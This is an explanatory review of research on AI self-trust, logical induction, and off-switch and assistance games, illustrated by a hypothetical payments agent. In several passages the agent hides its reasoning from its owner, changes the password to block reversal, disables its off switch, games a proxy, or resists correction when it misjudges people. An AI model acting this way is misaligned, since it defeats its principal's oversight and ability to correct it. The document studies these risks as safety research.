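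| Fine-Grained Fairness | V(*m*) = V(*d*, *r*) | Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and then giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | max_a V(*a*, *J*) ≥ max_b max_a V(*a*, *b*) | The agent expects to do at least as well by relying on the description *J* as by naming the best pair of acts |
| Action Coordination | *p*(*S* = *J*) = 1 | The agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair |
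| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | *p*(*f*(*o*′) = *S*) = 1 | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at *o*′, although it may not know what it will do |

The proof shows that *m* is worth no more than the best ordinary act:

1. V(*m*) = V(*d*, *r*), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(*d*, *r*) ≤ max_a V(*a*, *r*), because *d* is one of the ordinary acts the agent could do now.
3. max_a V(*a*, *r*) ≤ max_b max_a V(*a*, *b*), because *r* is one of the possible responses to *o*′.
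4. max_b max_a V(*a*, *b*) ≤ max_a V(*a*, *J*), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. max_a V(*a*, *J*) = max_a V(*a*, *S*), by Action Coordination, since the agent is certain that *J* and *S* are the same act.
6. max_a V(*a*, *S*) = max_a V(*a*), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do *S*, so adding this as a condition changes nothing.

This is the reasoning Demski and colleagues were looking for. In steps 4 to 6, the agent relies on the rule that will produce its other choice, without looking up the choice itself.

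An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, replaces Action Coordination with the assumption that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The button game always violates this assumption, because the best button to press one time is whichever button the agent presses the other time. Action Coordination can hold in the button game, for instance if the agent is sure it will press green.

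### How much do the assumptions rule out?

The button game also shows how demanding Faith in Joint Argmax is. If *q* is instead 0.5, green is worth $5 and red $2.50, so the agent will press green on both occasions and win $10. But it sees only a 50% chance that its other choice is green, while pressing green and forcing itself to press green next time would guarantee $10. It would therefore pay almost $5 to force itself to do something it was going to do anyway.

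In this case *S* and *J* are both green, and the agent can be certain that they are the same act and that it will do *S*. But it hasn't worked out that the act is green, so V(green, *J*) is $5, while Faith in Joint Argmax requires at least $10. Only two greens pay $10, so the agent would have to be sure of its other choice before the theorem applied.

The assumption is easier to satisfy in other problems. If two suppliers will charge the same price for the same timber next month, the agent can know what its order will cost without knowing which supplier it will choose. Even so, Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the agent undervalue *J* by some amount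 ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the conclusion becomes that self-modification is never better by more than ε. With *q* at 0.5, ε is $5, exactly what the agent would give up.

An agent that overvalues *J* still meets the assumption, which only sets a minimum. Suppose the payments agent catches 80% of forged invoices but is certain that it catches them all. It then sees no benefit in forcing itself to phone the supplier about the next doubtful invoice. This overconfidence makes the agent more stable but less deserving of the owner's trust.

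The fairness assumptions exclude environments that reward or punish a way of thinking. Demski and colleagues would count it as fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ and not Python. The theorems need some fairness assumption, because otherwise an environment could fine every agent that doesn't rewrite itself. But people have good reasons to care how an agent thinks. An owner who reads her agents' reasoning might shut one down for planning a fraud and keep another that has paid exactly the same invoices. An agent may then have a reason to change or hide its reasoning, and these theorems don't rule that out.

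Thinking also takes computing time. An agent could save some by rewriting itself to pay the rent every month without working out whether it should. Its payments would stay the same, so its outward behaviour alone wouldn't determine how well it did. Fairness leaves out this ordinary motive for self-modification. The change might be harmless until the landlord switched banks and the agent kept paying into the old account.

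Limited Self-Modification excludes many of the changes that would worry an owner most. Replacing a goal changes how an agent responds to almost everything, whereas Theorem 3 covers changes to a single response. Theorem 1 allows bigger changes, but only for an agent that has planned every response in advance. Demski and colleagues think they can loosen the restriction considerably, though they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

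All three theorems also show only that the agent has no strict preference for changing itself, so an agent that is indifferent might still do it. For example, if keeping a log for the owner makes no difference to the agent's expected utility, the agent has no reason either to keep the log or to force itself to stop.

### When any act might disrupt the agent

In the 2025 theorems, self-modification always works as intended. Real agents can damage themselves by accident, such as by installing a faulty update, so Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust*, lets any act disrupt the agent's computation.

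Under this approach, an agent's trust in its later decisions affects how careful it is to avoid disrupting them. Suppose restarting the firm's server saves £2 but has a 1% chance of wrecking the agent's next decision. If the agent expects that decision to be worth £300 intact and nothing if wrecked, the risk costs £3 and it should leave the server alone. If it expects only £100 from the intact decision, the risk costs £1 and it should restart the server. An agent that expected its next decision to do harm would have a reason to disrupt it.

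The word "communication" refers to the idea of improving the earlier theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), this idea interested the researcher Scott Garrabrant after Demski gave a talk on the theorems. The button game suggests why communication might help. Suppose the agent can leave itself a note of its first choice. Its response to a note saying "green" matters only if it did press green, and in that case pressing green again pays $10 and pressing red pays nothing. UDT 1.0 therefore presses green after reading such a note. If it can foresee this, it presses green the first time too, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself. Turning the idea into a theorem was harder. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and several drafts were discarded.

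### Which problems should a procedure have to handle?

An obvious objection is that nobody should choose a decision procedure for how it copes with Omega. *Coherent Care* offers a way to decide which problems count. It defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The result can depend on what the procedure would choose in several situations, including ones that a predictor only imagines, but it can't depend on the procedure's source code. This has much the same effect as a fairness assumption.

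Some well-known problems are defective by this standard. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, people who enjoy smoking should smoke. But an agent that follows CDT will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so its smoking is no evidence about its risk of cancer. The correlation doesn't hold for this agent, and if the agent believes it does, it is mistaken about its own situation.

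*Coherent Care* calls a problem "observation-calibrated" for a procedure if an agent using that procedure has beliefs after each observation that match the real probabilities given that observation. There is little point in criticising a procedure for a mistake it would lead to only in a problem the agent could never face.

Transparent Newcomb meets the calibration condition. The agent can see into both boxes, and Omega puts the million in the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. CDT and EDT both advise taking both boxes, so agents that follow them always find the large box empty and leave with $1,000. An agent that would leave the small box gets the million. The calibration condition doesn't restrict observations that have no chance of occurring, so Omega can base its choice on what a CDT agent would do if it saw a full box, even though that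 agent will never see one. For any single observation-calibrated problem, UDT gives the best procedure.

A stricter condition, subjective-state calibration, requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even when Omega is only imagining the agent. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that Omega asks for $10 would have to allow for a 50% chance that the coin really landed tails and the request is part of Omega's prediction. Paying costs $10 if the request is real and brings in $100 if it is imaginary, so the expected gain is again $45. An agent that updates on everything it knows would now pay as well. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but allows that the two conditions may be equally general.

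Some philosophers think CDT and UDT don't conflict because they answer different questions, with CDT correctly identifying the best act and UDT the best policy. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. This argument still leaves room for refusing to pay Omega. If the agent cares only about money in the world it is actually in, its choices after heads and after tails may not fully share a purpose. Demski calls this part of the theory unfinished.

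UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. CDT and EDT can use the agent's current beliefs, although CDT also needs causal information. Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback, and a serious one for questions of trust between humans and AI systems, which may not even describe the world in the same terms.

The choice of prior matters to a principal even if the agent shares her goals. Suppose the owner of the joinery firm must decide whether to let the agent deal with Omega. Before the coin toss she should, because she expects to gain $45. But if she knows the coin has landed heads, she expects the agent to hand over $10 of her money for nothing, and she would rather refuse Omega herself. She then has a good reason not to delegate, even though the agent has no reason to change itself.

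### A bad goal can tile too

An agent that trusts itself has nothing to gain, by its own beliefs and goals, from changing how it decides. Those beliefs may still be inaccurate, and the goals may not be good for anyone else. If the owner has independent evidence that both are sound, a tiling theorem gives her reason to expect that the agent won't choose to abandon them. Without that evidence, she has the same reason to expect any faults to last.

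None of the three proofs depends on what *u* measures. If the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold for the payments agent that cares only about discounts, it has no reason to force itself to call the supplier about the doubtful timber invoice. It would choose to pay, and would be content to let its later self pay the next one.

The theorems assume that the agent judges every possible future by the same *u*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by whatever goal it will have then, so it can gain by switching to a goal that is easier to satisfy. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee what self-modification will do to it and may drift into a new goal through indifference. Everitt and colleagues use "harmless"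 to mean that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, but its owner may want it to lose that goal if she chose it badly. *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent that keeps its goal may also have an incentive to interfere with the people who set and enforce that goal, if they stand in its way.

An agent can also get worse at serving its principal without changing its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a system that improves itself according to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real objective. The system's score on the real objective can fall while its goal stays the same. At the joinery firm, the proxy might be the number of invoices paid on time, which an agent could keep raising by checking them less.

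An agent's decision to change itself isn't good evidence that the change is an improvement either. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that edits itself only after proving that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Such an agent might adopt a more flexible method of detecting fraud that fits every past invoice perfectly, but lose the limits on flexibility that allowed it to learn from new ones. Its proof could still be correct, because it covers only the immediate gain.

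## Can trust hold when reasoning is limited and beliefs keep changing?

Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows how much its later choice will be worth. A real agent often can't know this, even when it has all the relevant facts. Suppose the payments agent also plans how to cut the joinery firm's timber. It knows next month's orders and the lengths in stock, which is enough to determine the plan that wastes the least wood, but there may be too many plans to check before the saw starts on Monday. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty, which means being unsure of something that follows from what you already know because you haven't had time to work it out.

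Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for limited reasoning, because it requires an agent to have a credence of 1 in every logical consequence of what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit and betting on it if it is 1. Probably no computer could do that calculation, and if nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, it makes sense to take the 0.6.

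The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can take money from someone who hasn't. To be safe from every Dutch book, you would have to know every logical consequence of your beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can keep winning.

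### A market in mathematical claims

Their reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical sentence every day. The price is its credence in that sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its posted prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might output every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

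The traders are computer programs that place orders based on the prices so far. Their computing time on day *n* can grow no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. On each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

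Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears, the trader might lose everything it has paid. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

*Logical Induction* proves that a computer program can meet the criterion for any process of deduction. The program simulates more and more traders each day, gives each one a budget, combines their orders and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit. This works only if each trader's orders change gradually as prices change. For example, a trader could bet on the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If it bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, it would win at any price. But if its orders change gradually, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither. The inductor's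 prices for sentences like this approach 50 cents.

A logical inductor can learn a pattern long before deduction confirms it. Suppose a fast program writes out a series of provable claims whose proofs quickly become enormous. The price of the *n*th claim on day *n* then approaches $1. If it kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. *Logical Induction* compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start believing the rest.

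The inductor can come to trust its own axioms in the same way. For any function *g* that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, if the axioms are consistent, the inductor's credence on day *n* that they yield no contradiction in a proof of *g*(*n*) symbols or fewer approaches 1. It never becomes certain that they are consistent for proofs of every length. The inductor learns from experience that its system is reliable, so it doesn't need the proof of reliability that the proof-based agents needed when they ran into Löb's theorem.

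### Trusting its own later beliefs

Write Pₙ for the inductor's credences on day *n*, Eₙ for the averages it calculates from them, and *m* for a later day. For any series of claims φₙ that a fast program can write out,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)],

where the difference between the two sides shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The inductor's credence today matches the credence it expects to have later. If the two kept differing, a trader could profit by trading one against the other.

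The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor would believe now if it learned that its later credence would be high. Roughly,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

This is the threshold condition of Total Trust, with the inductor's later self as the expert. The exact statement is

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*ₙ)] ≳ *p*ₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > *p*ₙ)].

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later credence is *p*ₙ or less, rises steadily to 1 over a narrow band above *p*ₙ, and stays at 1 above that. ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right by an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

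For example, suppose the payments agent has a credence of 0.3 that a cutting plan will waste less than 5% of the timber. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that another hour's computing will raise this credence clearly above 0.95. Ignoring the shrinking error, its credence that both the rise will happen and the plan will waste less than 5% must be at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

The band is needed because a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would make the theorem false for some sentences about the inductor's own later credences. Let φ be "My credence in this sentence on day *m* will be below 0.5." If the inductor learned that its credence in φ on day *m* would be 0.5 or more, it could infer that φ was false, so its credence in φ should fall to almost 0. The gradual version lets the inductor rely on its later beliefs in general while still expecting to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences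 like φ.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the inductor takes to reach this state. Its guarantee applies to a whole series of claims and not to any single one, such as whether Monday's cutting plan is good. It also covers only beliefs, and a later self with excellent beliefs could still use them badly. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its program is too inefficient for practical use and can't direct its computing time towards the claims that matter for a decision.

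### Learning whose advice to follow

Oesterheld and colleagues extend the approach from beliefs to choices. In each round, their agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and predicts a reward for choosing it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by choosing its option. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

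In a repeated version of the bet on π, the agent chooses each round between betting on a new distant digit and taking a sure payment *x* that varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*. This promise is always accurate, so the agent must eventually estimate at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. The bet seems to pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn the larger of *x* and 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by betting on the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and taking the sure payment when *x* is above 0.5.

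A boundedly rational inductive agent can also handle a choice that would be contradictory for an agent that knew everything. One option is worth 0.5. The other is worth 1 if the agent's program would reject it and 0 if the program would accept it. An agent that knew it would take the 0.5 would know the other option was worth 1 and switch to it. But if it knew it would switch, the other option would be worth 0. The boundedly rational agent learns to take the 0.5.

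The owner of the joinery firm may not want her agent to learn like this. Suppose a hypothesis repeatedly predicts big savings from paying invoices without checking them. The agent has to test the hypothesis several times before it can justify rejecting it, and in one of those tests it could pay the forged £4,000 invoice. The theory also counts only the reward in the current round, so if a test led the firm to lose its best supplier next month, that loss wouldn't count against the hypothesis.

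### When should an updateless agent act on what it has learned?

UDT judges every act by the agent's original credences, and a logical inductor's original credences can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". Suppose the payments agent gets a long sum wrong on its first day, and the wrong answer would have led it to commit the firm to a contract. If it later does the sum correctly but still acts on what it would have wanted to commit to on the first day, it will sign the contract. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry that Demski edited in 2026, describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn". The entry covers proposals for changing some of UDT's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

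The version of counterfactual mugging with practice tosses suggests when an updateless agent should behave as if it had learned. Suppose *k* of ten practice tosses land heads. Since every bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the real toss is (*k* + 1)/12.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after these same tosses, the limit for paying is a 10/11 chance of heads, as before. After nine heads the chance is 10/12, and being willing to pay is worth

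100 × 2/12 − 10 × 10/12 = $8.33.

After ten heads, the chance of another head is 11/12, and an agent willing to pay loses 83 cents on average. The agent should therefore refuse only if all ten practice tosses landed heads. It would make the same choice if it updated on the practice tosses but had to choose before the real one.

If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen, the agent should pay even after ten heads. Paying after ten heads costs $10 × 11/12 = $9.17 on average. But the agent's willingness to pay then also makes Omega more likely to pay out after every other set of practice tosses. Averaged over all the biases, the chance of tails is 1/2, so this is worth 1/2 × $100 = $50.

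Demski and colleagues explain the difference by splitting expected utility into branches, one for each thing that the agent might observe:

E_p[*u* | φ] = Σ_o *p*(*o* | φ) E_p[*u* | φ, *o*],

where φ says how the agent responds to one particular observation. Suppose φ has almost no effect on how likely each observation is, or on how well things go after the other observations. The response then matters only in its own branch, and UDT chooses as if it had updated. When Omega averages over all the practice tosses, a response in one branch changes the payoffs in the others, so UDT has a reason to ignore the evidence.

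Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. But it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They suggest counting the agent's full list of credences as the observation. A sentence describing the whole list is far longer than any sentence on it, so each day the inductor has no credence for the sentence that describes that day's credences.

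Sam Eisenstat proposed a variant called Bayesian logical induction, which assigns probabilities to these very long sentences. Each day's change in beliefs then counts as learning a fact, the new prices. Eisenstat's conditions still allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will match today's, even though they will change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would give a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

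### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to show that trust can hold under these conditions, using the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues. It is an unpublished draft with no named author, date or venue, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be more recent. It appears on the personal website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student whose projects include a paper on using "cyclic ablation" to remove deception from an AI model. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) describes the same kind of experiment, so the draft's author is probably Eduard Kapelko.

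The draft's first theorem showed that an agent which undervalues its later choice by ε sees at most ε to gain from modifying itself. The agent might also be wrong about which later act is best, or doubt that it will follow its own decision procedure. These mistakes add errors of their own, so that

gain from self-modification ≤ ε_value + ε_coordination + ε_procedure.

Each error enters at a separate step of the proof, and no later step multiplies it. If the agent undervalues its later choice by £3 and the other two errors are £1 each, forcing a response can look at most £5 better than the best ordinary act.

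To show that the errors shrink, the draft assumes that the same two decisions come up repeatedly. The agent keeps a table of estimated values for each pair of responses and picks the pair with the highest estimate. One hypothesis recommends the best pair and promises slightly less than its true value. As with the bets on π, the agent must eventually estimate nearly that much and earn it on average. Its average loss from choosing worse pairs therefore approaches zero.

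But an average error of zero still allows large errors now and then. Suppose the agent misjudges a choice by £1,000 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,024 rounds it has made 11 errors, for an average of £10.74 per round, and after about a million rounds the average is 2p. In any round with an error, it might wrongly see a £1,000 advantage in modifying itself, and a single permanent change could remove the property its owner was relying on.

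The other two errors shrink only under further conditions. One option is to require that the two branches are independent, so that the agent learns nothing about its response to one observation from its response to the other. Without independence, the agent can pick the worse act. Suppose act A is worth 0.9 if the agent's other response is favourable and 0.2 if it isn't, while act B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better either way. But if the agent expects the unfavourable response whenever it picks A and the favourable one whenever it picks B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it picks B.

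Besides independence, this approach requires one act to be best whatever the other response is. That excludes the button game, where the right button depends on which one the agent presses the other time. The approach also assumes that the act with the highest true value is not self-modifying, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

The draft also offers a version without independence, in which the agent's actual choice must be best against every other possible response. An agent can check this for itself, but it may settle for a policy that isn't the best available. This version still assumes that the best act isn't self-modifying.

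The draft's other solution is to require the agent to explore by trying every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The agent then learns what each pair is worth, including two greens in the button game, and the values don't need to be related in any special way. The average payoff from each pair must stay the same over time, which it won't if fraudsters adapt to the agent. An agent that faces a decision only once can't use this approach.

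An earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, noted that exploration breaks a similar argument, because an exploring agent doesn't always choose the act it rates highest. The draft avoids this problem by making exploration so rare that it doesn't affect the long-run average. The agent never has to try a permanent change to itself, because it can learn the same thing by pretending to make the change and responding as the change would have forced it to. But it does have to try all its ordinary acts, which might include emptying the firm's account.

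These results also require the agent and its modified successor to have the same credences. The draft leaves open what happens if the successor does its own learning. The agent would then have to judge beliefs that aren't its own, as a person always must when deciding whether to trust an AI system.

### One learner judging another

Demski's project with Anson Berns studies this case. The two learning processes in their model, one for human progress and one for progress in AI, are both logical inductors. *What Comes with Cheap Math* explains that Demski started by translating the results of Dorst and colleagues on deference into the setting of logical induction. This produced a general criterion of trustworthiness, which the post describes only in outline. Combining Total Trust with the self-trust theorem suggests a criterion along these lines:

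E_H[*X*ₙ · Ind(E_A[*X*ₙ] > *t*)] ≳ *t* · E_H[Ind(E_A[*X*ₙ] > *t*)],

where E_H is the human inductor's expectation on day *n*, E_A is the AI inductor's, and *X*ₙ is something that people care about, such as how well a proposed policy would turn out. If people learned that the AI system's estimate of *X*ₙ was above *t*, their own estimate should be at least about *t* too.

The self-trust theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only covers one inductor's beliefs at different times. People can learn how far to rely on an AI system from questions that eventually get an answer, as Hardy could with Ramanujan. The owner of the joinery firm will find out whether an invoice was genuine when the supplier confirms it or complains. But she may never find out for certain whether the firm treated an apprentice fairly. Demski gives a similar motivation for the project, which is that people have to give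 AI systems feedback on moral questions they are often unsure about themselves.

Demski and Berns have used the criterion to assess specific proposals for making an AI trustworthy. Berns has focused on negative results, in which a proposal fails, and Demski on positive ones. The post mentions many potential results but states no theorems, so it doesn't yet give a principal a reason to prefer one proposal over another.

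They did most of the mathematics in conversation with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic AI model, which Demski asked to verify everything in Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof that Lean accepts is correct, but it may not prove what its English description claims. At the time of the post, Demski had not read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements, and had instead questioned Claude about whether they matched the informal claims. This had already exposed several large mismatches, and Demski expected to find more. The post also notes that you can often get Lean to accept a proof by adding an assumption, and Lean can't check whether that assumption is true of the world.

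Demski sees big gaps between the model and reality, even if all the results hold up. The model's decision theory is naive, since it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and doesn't account for the arguments for updateless decision theory (UDT). The model also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, so an AI system that caused a supplier to fail by forecasting its failure would seem accurate and therefore trustworthy. Finally, the approach addresses only outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective for an AI system. It offers no way to prevent training from producing a system with a different goal.

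The post promised a draft written and checked by a human, which Demski expected to take at least a couple more weeks. In November 2026, *Abram Demski*, MATS's page for people who want to work with Demski, still listed when one inductor should trust another as an open question.

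## Can an agent be designed to accept being overruled?

A principal who can undo an agent's decisions needs less confidence in the agent before she hands them over. In an earlier example, delegating opened up an extra act that would cost the principal 10, and she was right to delegate only if the probability of misalignment, *m*, was below about 0.0275. Now suppose she would notice that act nine times in ten and could reverse it completely. Its expected cost falls to 1, so delegating is worth

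0.9(1 − *m*) − *m* = 0.9 − 1.9*m*.

This beats the 0.6 she gets on her own as long as *m* is below about 0.16. She could also start the agent on small tasks and widen its authority later, knowing she can take it back.

The calculation assumes that the agent lets her reverse what it did. An agent that has emptied the firm's account would prefer that she didn't, and it might change the password before she could. If every misaligned agent did this, the limit would drop back to 0.0275.

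An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing it. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". The payments agent that counts only discounts can't collect any after its owner switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to disable the switch if it can.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch enabled. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the act would be for her, which she knows.

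Let the act be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1. A reliable human allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.7(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3*e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*.

The robot should therefore wait as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

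In general, write *U* for the value of the act and π(*U*) for the probability that the human allows an act of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The result is much like Good's theorem about free information, with the human's answer as the information. If the human pressed the switch at random, her answer would carry no information and the robot would have no reason to wait for it.

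They also study a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how fast her willingness to allow the act rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. A robot shouldn't wait for a human's decision if it is nearly certain of the act's value and the human can hardly tell good acts from bad ones. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

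### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. In an assistance game, an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know at the start and learns about from her actions. Suppose the payments agent thinks the owner is equally likely to care only about money or to also like paying small suppliers early. It expects her to pay a small supplier early 10% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. When it sees her do so once, its credence in the second case rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. It can also ask her, or delay a payment until it knows more.

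Solving such games exactly is very hard. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a proof that choosing the best action can be intractable even when every action has a predictable result. But it also describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

As an agent learns, it becomes more confident and has less reason to wait. If the probability that the act is good rises from 0.7 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for a reliable human is worth 9.9. The robot will now wait only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If asking her reduces the payoff by more than 0.2, it won't wait even if she never errs.

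If the agent's confidence is well founded, the principal loses little by losing her veto, which was worth only 0.2. But she has to rely on that confidence being justified, and she wanted the switch partly in case it wasn't. A designer could keep the agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many options.

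### When the agent misjudges people

*The Veto Variable* recounts researcher Ryan Carey's objection that an agent with a wrong model of people can resist correction even inside an assistance game. Suppose the human in the original example errs 5% of the time, but the agent estimates that she errs 50% of the time. The agent values waiting at 0.5 and acting at 1, so it acts. At her true error rate, waiting would have been worth 6.35. Her protests won't change the agent's decision either, because it treats them as no more reliable than coin tosses.

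An agent may also have reason not to ask a person if it could mishear the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that Alice would accept the booking, and its average value would then be 45. If Rob mishears her answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so a 1.3% chance of mishearing is enough to make Rob book without asking.

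Neth adds that some agents may not value learning at all, because they don't meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a real agent can only approximate it. An agent that knows this about itself may sometimes do better to refuse free information. A designer may also have good reasons to make an agent risk-averse in ways the theorem doesn't allow.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, in which the human is the only source of information. Suppose she errs 20% of the time, and the agent would err 10% of the time if it investigated by itself. Waiting for her is then worth 4.4, and investigating is worth 5.7. After investigating, the agent would follow its own finding even if she disagreed, so it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide.

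Uncertainty can still be useful despite these objections. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is only partly rational, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty isn't enough, because the agent must also judge her reliability correctly.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each party some information that the other lacks. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff for not running the code is 0.

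| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0. Together, these choices are worth 1 on average. The best they can do without talking is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average.

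The user gains from this disobedience because the assistant shares her goals. But an assistant with bad goals would also run code without asking, and she can't tell the two apart by watching. Obvious remedies, such as giving the user more information, can also backfire. Garber and colleagues construct a variant in which the assistant always waits when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but sometimes acts without asking when she knows the whole number.

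The best remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it has seen. If it could say "legacy" or "modern", she would run the code only in the two good cases, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when an assistant can report everything it observes, always deferring is among the best arrangements. But some agents can't report everything. A payments agent that has read ten thousand invoices, for example, can't pass all of them on to the owner. When an assistant can send only a limited amount of information, letting it send more can make it defer less.

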